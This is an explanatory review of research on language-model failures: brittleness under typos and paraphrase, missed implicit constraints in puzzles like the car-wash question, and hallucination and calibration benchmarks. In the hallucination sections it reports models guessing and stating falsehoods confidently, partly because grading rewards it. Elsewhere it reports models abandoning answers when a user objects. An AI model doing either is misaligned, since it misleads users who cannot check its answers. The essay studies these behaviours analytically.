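The finding that holds up best is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the 31 moves for a five-disc Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with many published solutions, so familiarity is a likely explanation, but the puzzles also differ in kind, which could explain the result too. Nezhurina and colleagues similarly object that the whole design changes difficulty and length together, whereas Alice's problem stays equally hard in every version. Later models can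 also write and run programs, as Astra did in its maze game, so copying out thousands of moves is a less useful test of their abilities.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much wider range of changes. They altered the wording with typos, missing words or extra spaces. They also padded questions with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many points scores fell under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

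| Model | Altered words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The typo test was severe, giving each word a 50% chance of a typo. Claude lost 4.3 points, which seems fairly robust, though extra spaces hurt it more. GPT-5 lost 9.3, but it was run with minimal reasoning, which doesn't show its best performance. Paraphrasing, the change closest to what people usually mean by rewording, hardly affected most of the models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by using more standard language.

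They also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the version of the question:

brittleness = V(prompt) / (V(item) + V(prompt))

V(item) is the variation between questions, and V(prompt) is the average variation between versions of the same question. Suppose a model gets one question right in all four versions and another right in only two. Its average scores on the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so V(item) is 0.0625. The variation between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so V(prompt) is 0.125 and brittleness is two-thirds.

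Brittleness was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Brittleness is a share rather than an error rate, so a model that is right 99% of the time would still have a brittleness close to 100% if its few errors were scattered evenly over the questions. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their figure includes ordinary randomness, and they call it an upper bound.

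Written reasoning raised Claude's accuracy overall but did little for its robustness. Across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 right answers wrong. Perturbations lowered accuracy by 2.8 points without reasoning (from 92.0% to 89.2%) and by 2.4 points with it (from 93.0% to 90.6%).

Reasoning seems to help less when a perturbation disrupts the reasoning itself. GPT-5 graded Claude's reasoning slightly lower on perturbed questions, and better reasoning tended to accompany right answers. But GPT-5 was given the correct answers, which may have influenced its grades even though it was told to ignore whether Claude was right. In a smaller test of 100 school maths problems, *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42% to 90%, and that typos then lowered it to 70%.

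Some of the worst results in *Brittlebench* have little to do with logic. Llama 3.3 70B's score on a programming test fell from 47.6% to 1.8% when words in the prompt were altered, largely because the model copied the broken words into its code, where a stray space stops a program from running. On school maths, the same model scored only 53.8% on unaltered questions. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 76% in Apple's test two years earlier, with worked examples to follow, so I suspect that many of the newer model's errors came from how it presented its answers.

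### Results from late 2026 and what explains them

The latest results are small or selective. *Magenta* (September 2026) used another model to paraphrase all 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem, and the 7-billion-weight version's score fell from 80% to 70%, a loss of three. When the models could check their work with the proof checker Lean, both solved every problem in both wordings.

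*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) reports much larger falls on olympiad problems. GPT-5.2 went from 100% to 60% on one rephrased problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 30% on another with typos. The researchers chose these problems as examples of what can go wrong, so the results are little evidence of how often it does. The scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs each. With so few runs, a fall from six right answers to three would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

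Chance becomes a more serious problem when a test takes the worst result from many versions. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes the scoring rule for the same competition, which applies to problems a model always solves in their original form. The rule labels the model's success "spurious" if accuracy falls by 25 points or more on any of seven kinds of change. A model that is right 90% of the time on every version, with ten tries at each, would still have a 40% chance of getting that label on such a problem.

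Chance therefore accounts for some of the recent reports, but not for the failures on the Alice and kiwi problems. Memorised answers explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's uneven results on the Alice problems well, but not why GPT-4o kept its score when the names and numbers changed, or how Mythos 5 did so well on new olympiad problems. Memorised methods are a better explanation. For example, a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem will do well until one of the numbers is irrelevant.

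The *Brittlebench* results best fit the explanation that models are sensitive to uncommon wording. Typos break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase by another language model stays close to the kind of text models are trained on. GPT-5 is an exception, since it did worse on paraphrases, though the size of the drop varied widely from test to test. This sensitivity is a defect, but a fairly mild one in the larger models, and it is different from being unable to follow the logic.

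A model can also be too stable. In one of Štefánik and colleagues' examples, experts changed an olympiad problem so that it had no solution, and the right response was to say so. Qwen3.5's score fell from 100% to 10%. Harmless rewording would not have revealed this failure of selectivity.

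## Why do models miss what a situation makes obvious?

Usually the model has the fact it needs, but a more prominent detail in the question outweighs it. In the best-known example, from 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash.

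Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a larger test, in which each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first try, 11 of the 53 were right. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and the older 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. At least one of the 11 correct first answers was an accident. Perplexity's Sonar's reason for driving was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving therefore pollutes less. It gave the same reason in the reruns but chose "walk" all ten times.

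The survey company Rapidata put the same question, with the same two options, to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. GPT-5's score was similar, at seven in ten, but it came from one system that kept changing its answer, while each person answered only once. Many of those people might give the same answer every time. They may also have tapped a button without much thought.

The original question is now a poor test of new models. The IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that models had already learned it from Reddit. Similar questions still show large differences between models. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested ten models on 16 scenarios in which some object has to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the action that brought it there. DeepSeek V4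 Pro did so 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%. When the task was to have new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. The study did not include any Fable or GPT-6 model.

### How a short distance outweighs the need for the car

Li and colleagues wanted to know how the two considerations combine, so they used seven open models whose probabilities they could read directly. They gave each model a score:

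s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

Researchers asked the car wash question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the café is near. A positive score favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | First prefers driving for coffee | First prefers driving to the car wash |
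|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In six of the seven models, the car wash score starts well above zero and falls as the distance grows, much as the coffee score does. If the need for the car settled the matter, the score would stay below zero however short the trip. The correlation between the car wash and coffee curves is between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car wash curve is lower by an average of 2 to 10 points, depending on the model. The need for the car therefore shifts the models towards driving, but only as one consideration among others, and on short trips the distance outweighs it. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favours walking to the car wash by about 130 to 1, and it doesn't switch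 to driving until 2 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B prefers driving at every distance when the task requires the car. Its preference for walking is weak even when the task is to get coffee 10 metres away, so the need for the car only has to shift its answer slightly. Li and colleagues conclude that the same two considerations influence it as influence the other models, and that it gets the right answer because its initial preference for walking is weaker.

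That conclusion is less secure than the one about the other six. A model could understand that the car has to come and still be more confident about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres, which would also produce a sloping curve below zero. The method also made every model answer without writing anything first. In Wunderlich's test, where models gave reasons, GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in only one of ten tries. The sweep is therefore more useful for explaining how distance influences models' answers than for predicting what a particular model will tell a user.

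### Asking the question with and without the catch

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have accounted for the need to bring the car, or it may recommend driving everywhere. Changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash can distinguish these explanations. The model should now recommend walking if it had accounted for the car, but it will still recommend driving if it does so for every trip.

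Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of questions on this principle. One version of each pair contains an unstated constraint, and the other removes it by changing as little as possible. In one pair the only change is from a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. Each of the ten models answered every version seven times. Selectivity is then

S = pA − pR

where pA is how often the model chooses the constrained action (such as driving) when the constraint applies, and pR is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is absent. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so it scores 0, the same as one that always says "walk".

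| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

For GPT-5.4 the calculation is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. It is right on 92% of the trick versions and 69% of the versions without a trick, an average of 80.5%, so testing only the trick versions would overstate its accuracy. The same is true of all ten models, because they all apply constraints that aren't there more often than they miss real ones. Testing only the trick versions also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on those, with every answer correct, but fourth on the pairs.

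DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters means little, because its margin of error (0.82 to 0.92) includes the human score. The human score is also too high, because the same ratings were used to choose the test questions. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version. Under that rule the raters could not have scored below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however much the scenarios that Li and colleagues discarded had confused people. A fair comparison would need a new group of raters.

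Selectivity also weights the two kinds of error equally, though in practice one is often worse. Driving to the car wash to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but walking there to wash the car leaves it unwashed. A cautious adviser might reasonably lean towards driving. But the gift card version is still needed to test whether a model noticed why driving matters.

The models imagined absent constraints at similar rates in every kind of scenario, but they missed real constraints most often in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be present. The average pA was 0.73 in those cases and between 0.92 and 1.00 in the other four kinds, which include a shop that doesn't offer the service and a tool that can't do the job. Li and colleagues don't establish why. One possibility is that people almost never write down that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, so this requirement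 rarely appears in the training data.

### Having the fact and failing to use it

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this kind of failure "salience bias". Their test has 1,145 requests that look like planning problems but depend on something impossible. A user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. Each request includes about six numbers, such as prices or distances, that invite a calculation. A model passes if it identifies what is impossible and doesn't go on to produce a plan.

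Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Scores fell as the number of distracting figures rose. These percentages do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept only requests that a strong model had already failed, and rewrote the ones that models handled correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the four models used for this selection, so the test was partly designed to make the two highest-scoring models fail.

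When a model had mentioned the problem but gone ahead anyway, Wu and colleagues asked it again without the surrounding task. All four models they retested gave the right response more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That seems right for these cases, but it is unsurprising because the models had already mentioned the problem. The researchers did not retest the cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which are the ones where knowledge might be missing.

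The wording of the instructions can change the result completely. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions, with the car wash 100 metres away.

| Instructions | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
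| Adviser, plus a four-step method | 85% |
| Adviser, method and facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

The method, borrowed from advice on job interviews, has the model write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. In all 17 successful runs with the method alone, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is the natural continuation. Supplying only the facts was much less effective. Given the information that the car was a Honda Civic in the driveway at home, the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs.

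Jo tested only one question on one model, with no version that lacked the catch, so the method might simply have made the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues checked for that with similar instructions, telling four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly raised selectivity, by 0.04. Listing the conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points in an earlier, unpaired test. On the pairs, it made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because the model started finding conditions in the harmless versions too.

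Wu and colleagues also report that a reminder to check whether a task is feasible greatly improves results. Their test has no harmless versions of its tasks, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks.

Models can also make this kind of mistake when grading answers. Li and colleagues removed the constraint from some questions and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. When they told it about the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. Without that information, it graded all 96 correctly.

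### How the newest models do on easy questions

The longest record of progress comes from SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, and each model answers five times, with instructions to pick the most realistic answer. Those instructions give the model a useful hint that realism matters, which the car wash question does not.

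OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, against a human baseline of 83.7%. By late 2025 the best score was Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4%. In June 2026 Doroshenko listed Claude Fable as the new leader at 81.9%, and models passed the human baseline soon afterwards. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a snapshot from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, with the standard GPT-6 Astra about level with people at 83.6%.

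The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. With 225 answers in total, it is uncertain by about five points either way, and by more once differences between people are taken into account. The best models' lead of three points is within that margin, so it is safer to say that they have caught up with this small group. Some of the questions are also public, so newer models may have trained on them. Still, a rise of 45 points is far too large to be noise, and it contradicts the idea that models can't learn to handle such questions.

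The remaining weakness seems to be that models occasionally, rather than generally, miss the point of easy questions, especially in pictures. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts arranged in families of four. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual prompts right, but on average they got all four in a family right only 85.8% of the time.

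Much of this gap, which Kelly and colleagues present as a hidden lack of reliability, would arise even if errors were scattered at random. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four in a row right about 89% of the time. The figure does show that the errors are spread over many families, which makes them hard to predict. Across the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text.

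Models make some visual mistakes consistently. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf with gaps between the books and asks whether two more would fit. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrongly said no on all three attempts. In another picture, the models mistook an aircraft's crew for visitors, although open access panels show that the people around it are crew. Elorian chose these examples to illustrate failure, and not all of them are clear-cut. In one, the models said that a traveller had entered a painting from the lower left, while the official answer is the bottom edge.

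### What a conversation adds

The questions so far were each asked separately. In a conversation, the model also has to keep track of what came earlier, and its own earlier answers can lead to later mistakes.

IBM describes an example by the Instagram comedian Phil Nguyen, who told several models that a friend had given him a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. The cup was upside down. The models said that nobody could drink from it, and ChatGPT suggested that it was a novelty cup. Nguyen then showed ChatGPT a photo, but its answer didn't change. When he turned the cup the right way up on camera, ChatGPT said that it must be reversible. The photo and the demonstration each made the right answer easier to find, but ChatGPT fitted both to the interpretation it already had. This was a comedy routine, not an experiment, but it resembles the ARC-AGI-3 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 kept acting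 on a false theory of how a game worked.

Long instructions can do similar damage by making a model commit to an answer too early. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs when given the four-step method alone. When Jo placed the method inside more than 60 lines of instructions for an interview-coaching product, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, in 20 runs each. Jo thinks one of the product's instructions, "Lead with specifics", pushed the model to answer before it had reasoned. One reply began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, identified that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

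Length and conflicting instructions changed together in this experiment, so it can't say which did the harm. All the runs also had the model's extended reasoning switched off, which would have let it think before its first visible word. Jo cites other studies that separate the factors better:

- Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) lengthened the input while keeping the task the same, and found that reasoning began to get worse at about 3,000 tokens, far below what the models could accept.
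- Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) gave 20 leading models up to 500 simple instructions at once, each requiring a particular keyword. At the maximum, even the best followed only 68% of them, and models tended to favour the earlier ones.
- Di Maio and Gozzi (2025) combined six language tasks in a single prompt. Performance fell by 38.8% for Gemma 3 4B but by only 3.7% for Qwen3 4B, a model of the same size, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

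These results all predate the current models, some of which work on tasks for days. They are better evidence of a general tendency than of how much performance a model like GPT-6 Astra loses.

Users can also change a model's answer by objecting. Whenever Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Without special instructions, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. With the four-step method, it corrected two of its three failures. Jo suggests that a structured argument for the wrong answer is harder to abandon, but three failures are too few to support that.

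The 19 corrections are also ambiguous. Jo acknowledges that the question was leading, and a model that gives in to every objection would have done even better. Such a model would also abandon a right answer when a user mistakenly insisted that walking was fine. The paired approach could account for this by measuring how often a model drops wrong answers after a sound objection and subtracting how often it drops right answers after a mistaken one. A model that always gives in would score zero.

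The salience-bias test gives some idea of how readily models go along with a user's mistake, though its users never argued. Wu and colleagues counted the cases in which a model pointed out early that a request was impossible and then worked through it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on 13.5% of all requests, GPT-5.5 on 21.7% and GLM-5.1 on 44.0%. The scoring counts all of these replies as failures, although a clear warning followed by the calculation the user asked for may be more useful than a flat refusal.

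### Are these questions fair?

When the car wash question spread, some people blamed the person asking, with some justification. People normally ask for advice about options that are both open to them, so asking whether to walk or drive implies that walking would work. A listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash, or that the speaker wants to book a wash for later. IBM's Danilevsky sees such puzzles as tests of whether a model can guess what the user intends, and says that a deliberately murky question proves little. The question seems to mislead people too, since 28.5% of them chose walking. The plucked-chicken puzzle was similarly misleading because its wording implied a person.

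Li and colleagues had people rate how natural their scenarios sounded. They had planned to require an average of at least 4 out of 5, but no scenario that met their other conditions scored that high, so they lowered the threshold to 3. Questions that hide an obvious requirement apparently tend to sound odd, perhaps because nobody who understood the requirement would need to ask.

But this doesn't excuse most of the wrong answers. The models rarely wrote that they were assuming the car was somewhere else. The reasons they gave were that 50 metres is a short walk and that walking saves fuel. When Jo ruled out that assumption by telling Claude that the car was in the driveway at home, Claude still usually recommended walking. The objection also applies less to the paired scenarios than to the original question, because at least four in five people agreed on what to do in each version.

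Asking users what they mean would solve the problem, but Danilevsky and her colleague Chris Hay both think people would find constant questions annoying. A better reply would be to recommend driving "unless the car is already there", which covers both readings, but the forced choice between two words rules it out. To give that reply, the model would also have to notice that there are two readings.

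Hay offers a more practical defence, arguing that the models that fail are typically small or have their reasoning switched off. This fits the success of the largest Claude and Gemini models. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its default setting and did not test whether more reasoning would have helped it. But DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons before it answers, still missed about one in seven of the cases where an object had to be present. The default setting also matters most to users, because someone who doesn't see the catch has no reason to ask the model to think harder.

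## Why do models state falsehoods, and do they know when they do not know?

Most false statements come from a model that lacks a fact and guesses instead of saying so. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Models often have a usable signal of how likely a guess is to be right, but they differ greatly in how much they act on it. On a test of hard factual questions in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered about 2% of questions incorrectly, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 17%.

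### Missing facts, failed retrieval and guesses

A model may state a falsehood because it never learned the fact. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was found after Claude's training, so in July Claude denied that anyone had found one. More often the fact is merely obscure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and they dated the dissertation 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year was 2001.

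A model may also have learned a fact and fail to retrieve it. In the Reversal Curse, the best-documented case, GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's parent, but often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. It had therefore stored many of the facts it failed to give. Outside observers can't easily tell whether a model lacks a fact or just fails to retrieve it. A correct answer to a reworded question proves that the model had the fact, but however many rewordings fail, another might still succeed.

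Models sometimes guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had probably never learned the date, but it could still have said that it didn't know.

Some errors don't fit any of these descriptions. Training text contains falsehoods, which models can repeat. DeepSeek-V3 also counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which is not a fact that anyone needs to look up. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one D. (It left out an E, which didn't affect the count.)

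### Why pre-training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. They compare producing valid statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. For a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors, they prove that, apart from some correction terms,

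error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

A model that missorts 10% of the pile will therefore write errors at least about 20% of the time. Birthdays are especially hard to sort, because a person's name gives no clue to the date, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a rough idea of how many such errors to expect. This draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The chance that the next mention concerns someone not yet in the collection is then about 20%. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about that share of birthdays wrong.

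The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Pre-training pushes models towards calibration, because a systematically overconfident model could predict text better just by scaling its probabilities down.

The "must" in the title of an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), applies only to models that are calibrated in this sense. A program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The argument explains where errors start, but not why they persist after post-training, which developers often use to reduce them.

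### Why guessing pays

For that, Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, which beats zero. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50%. With a penalty of nine, it pays only above 90%.

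| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

"I don't know" scores zero in every column. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for it. They suggest that existing benchmarks should adopt penalties and state them in the question, so that a model knows how sure it has to be. For a threshold of 75%, for example, the penalty should be three points. (The paper prints two, which doesn't match its own formula.)

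The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish that grading made released models guess. Some evidence suggests it did. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, though this comparison can't identify which rewards made calibration worse. Models also guess when the rules discourage it, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. A model that used the best strategy for each test would not guess in such cases, so guessing is more plausibly a habit acquired in training.

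### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that penalises guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Models have no search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A grader model would mark "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and "I would need to check a source" as not attempted.

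The two main measures are

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so it is not the share of its answers that are false. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, as many as any model, but its hallucination rate was 81%. The index runs from −100 to 100, and Claude 4.1 Opus led at that time with only 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36.

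A year later the best score is 67. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting is the most accurate model, with 79% of questions right. Since its index is 67, it must have been wrong on 79 − 67 = 12% of questions. That leaves 9% that it declined or got partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. (Rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

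Most of the figures for the other models in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column and the values marked "about" are calculated from the published numbers using the same arithmetic.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, out of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 67 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17 |
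| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 4 or 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on this version was 50%, the same as Opus 5.5's. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Astra answered 63% of questions correctly on the previous version and had a hallucination rate of 51%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 54%.

Fable's hallucination rate looks very high beside its accuracy, partly because it answers so many questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and declines to answer 38. Its hallucination rate is 24% (12 of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly). If it then learns the answers to 29 of the questions it used to decline, it still gets 12 wrong, but its rate rises to 57% (12 of 21). When Fable gives an answer, it is wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 21% for Opus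 5.5 and 4% for Argon. These error rates are more useful than the hallucination rate to someone who can't check the answers.

A model doesn't need much knowledge to get a low rate either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%, and judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion weights.

Models with web search can look up many of the facts they lack, so these tests overstate how often such errors reach users. But a model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, and could get the answer wrong by searching for "Multi Client Persistence".

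### Better self-knowledge or more refusals?

Gemini's hallucination rate fell sharply. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, had a rate of about 49% on the first version of the test. Artificial Analysis reported 15% for Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and by 28 October the figure was 4%.

The fall from 15% to 4% came with a change of test. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced the day before, dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. The company warns on its methodology page that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Astra's rate barely moved, so the new version wasn't easier for every model. Argon's rate may have fallen because faulty questions had caused many of its errors. When a model seldom answers wrongly, mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

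The earlier fall, from 49% to 15%, is more informative because both models took the first version:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% |

Argon answered 19 fewer questions than its predecessor, which answered 77. Withholding 19 of those 77 answers at random would have removed about 14 right answers and 5 wrong ones, but Argon gave 5 fewer right answers and 14 fewer wrong ones. Its extra refusals fell mainly on questions it would have got wrong, which requires some ability to tell those from questions it would have got right. The comparison is rough, since the two models don't know exactly the same facts.

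These figures still don't establish that Argon's self-knowledge is better than its predecessor's. Gemini 3.1 Pro might have been just as able to tell which answers were doubtful and given them anyway. Testing this would require running both models under several stated penalties for wrong answers. A model with good self-knowledge would answer fewer questions as the penalty rose, dropping the answers most likely to be wrong. If Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Argon at every level of caution, then only the willingness to guess had changed.

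Caution can also lower a model's score. Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Argon despite its higher hallucination rate, because it got 10 more questions in every 100 right and only 2 or 3 more wrong. Either Carbon has learned more facts, or Argon declined questions it could have answered correctly. Carbon's hallucination rate also varies with its reasoning setting, and Artificial Analysis lists it as 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high. Longer reasoning may produce a plausible wrong answer, which the model then gives instead of declining.

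### Signals of uncertainty

A model can't reliably refuse the questions it would get wrong unless something in it separates answers that are likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. To look for such a signal, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study that Kalai and colleagues cite. The larger models' estimates were fairly well calibrated. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the researchers added a relevant document to the input.

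On unfamiliar kinds of task, these predictions still carried information, but the percentages became less reliable. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on some trivia questions and some legal questions, and gets 90% of the trivia questions right but only 60% of the legal ones. Within each subject, higher confidence might still mean a better chance of being right. But if trivia results were used to set a rule that the model refuses any question unless its confidence is above 80%, the rule would let through too many legal errors. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't help decide which questions to refuse.

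Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays were a clear warning that it was guessing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. In its simplest form, their measure is

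H = −Σ p(m) log p(m)

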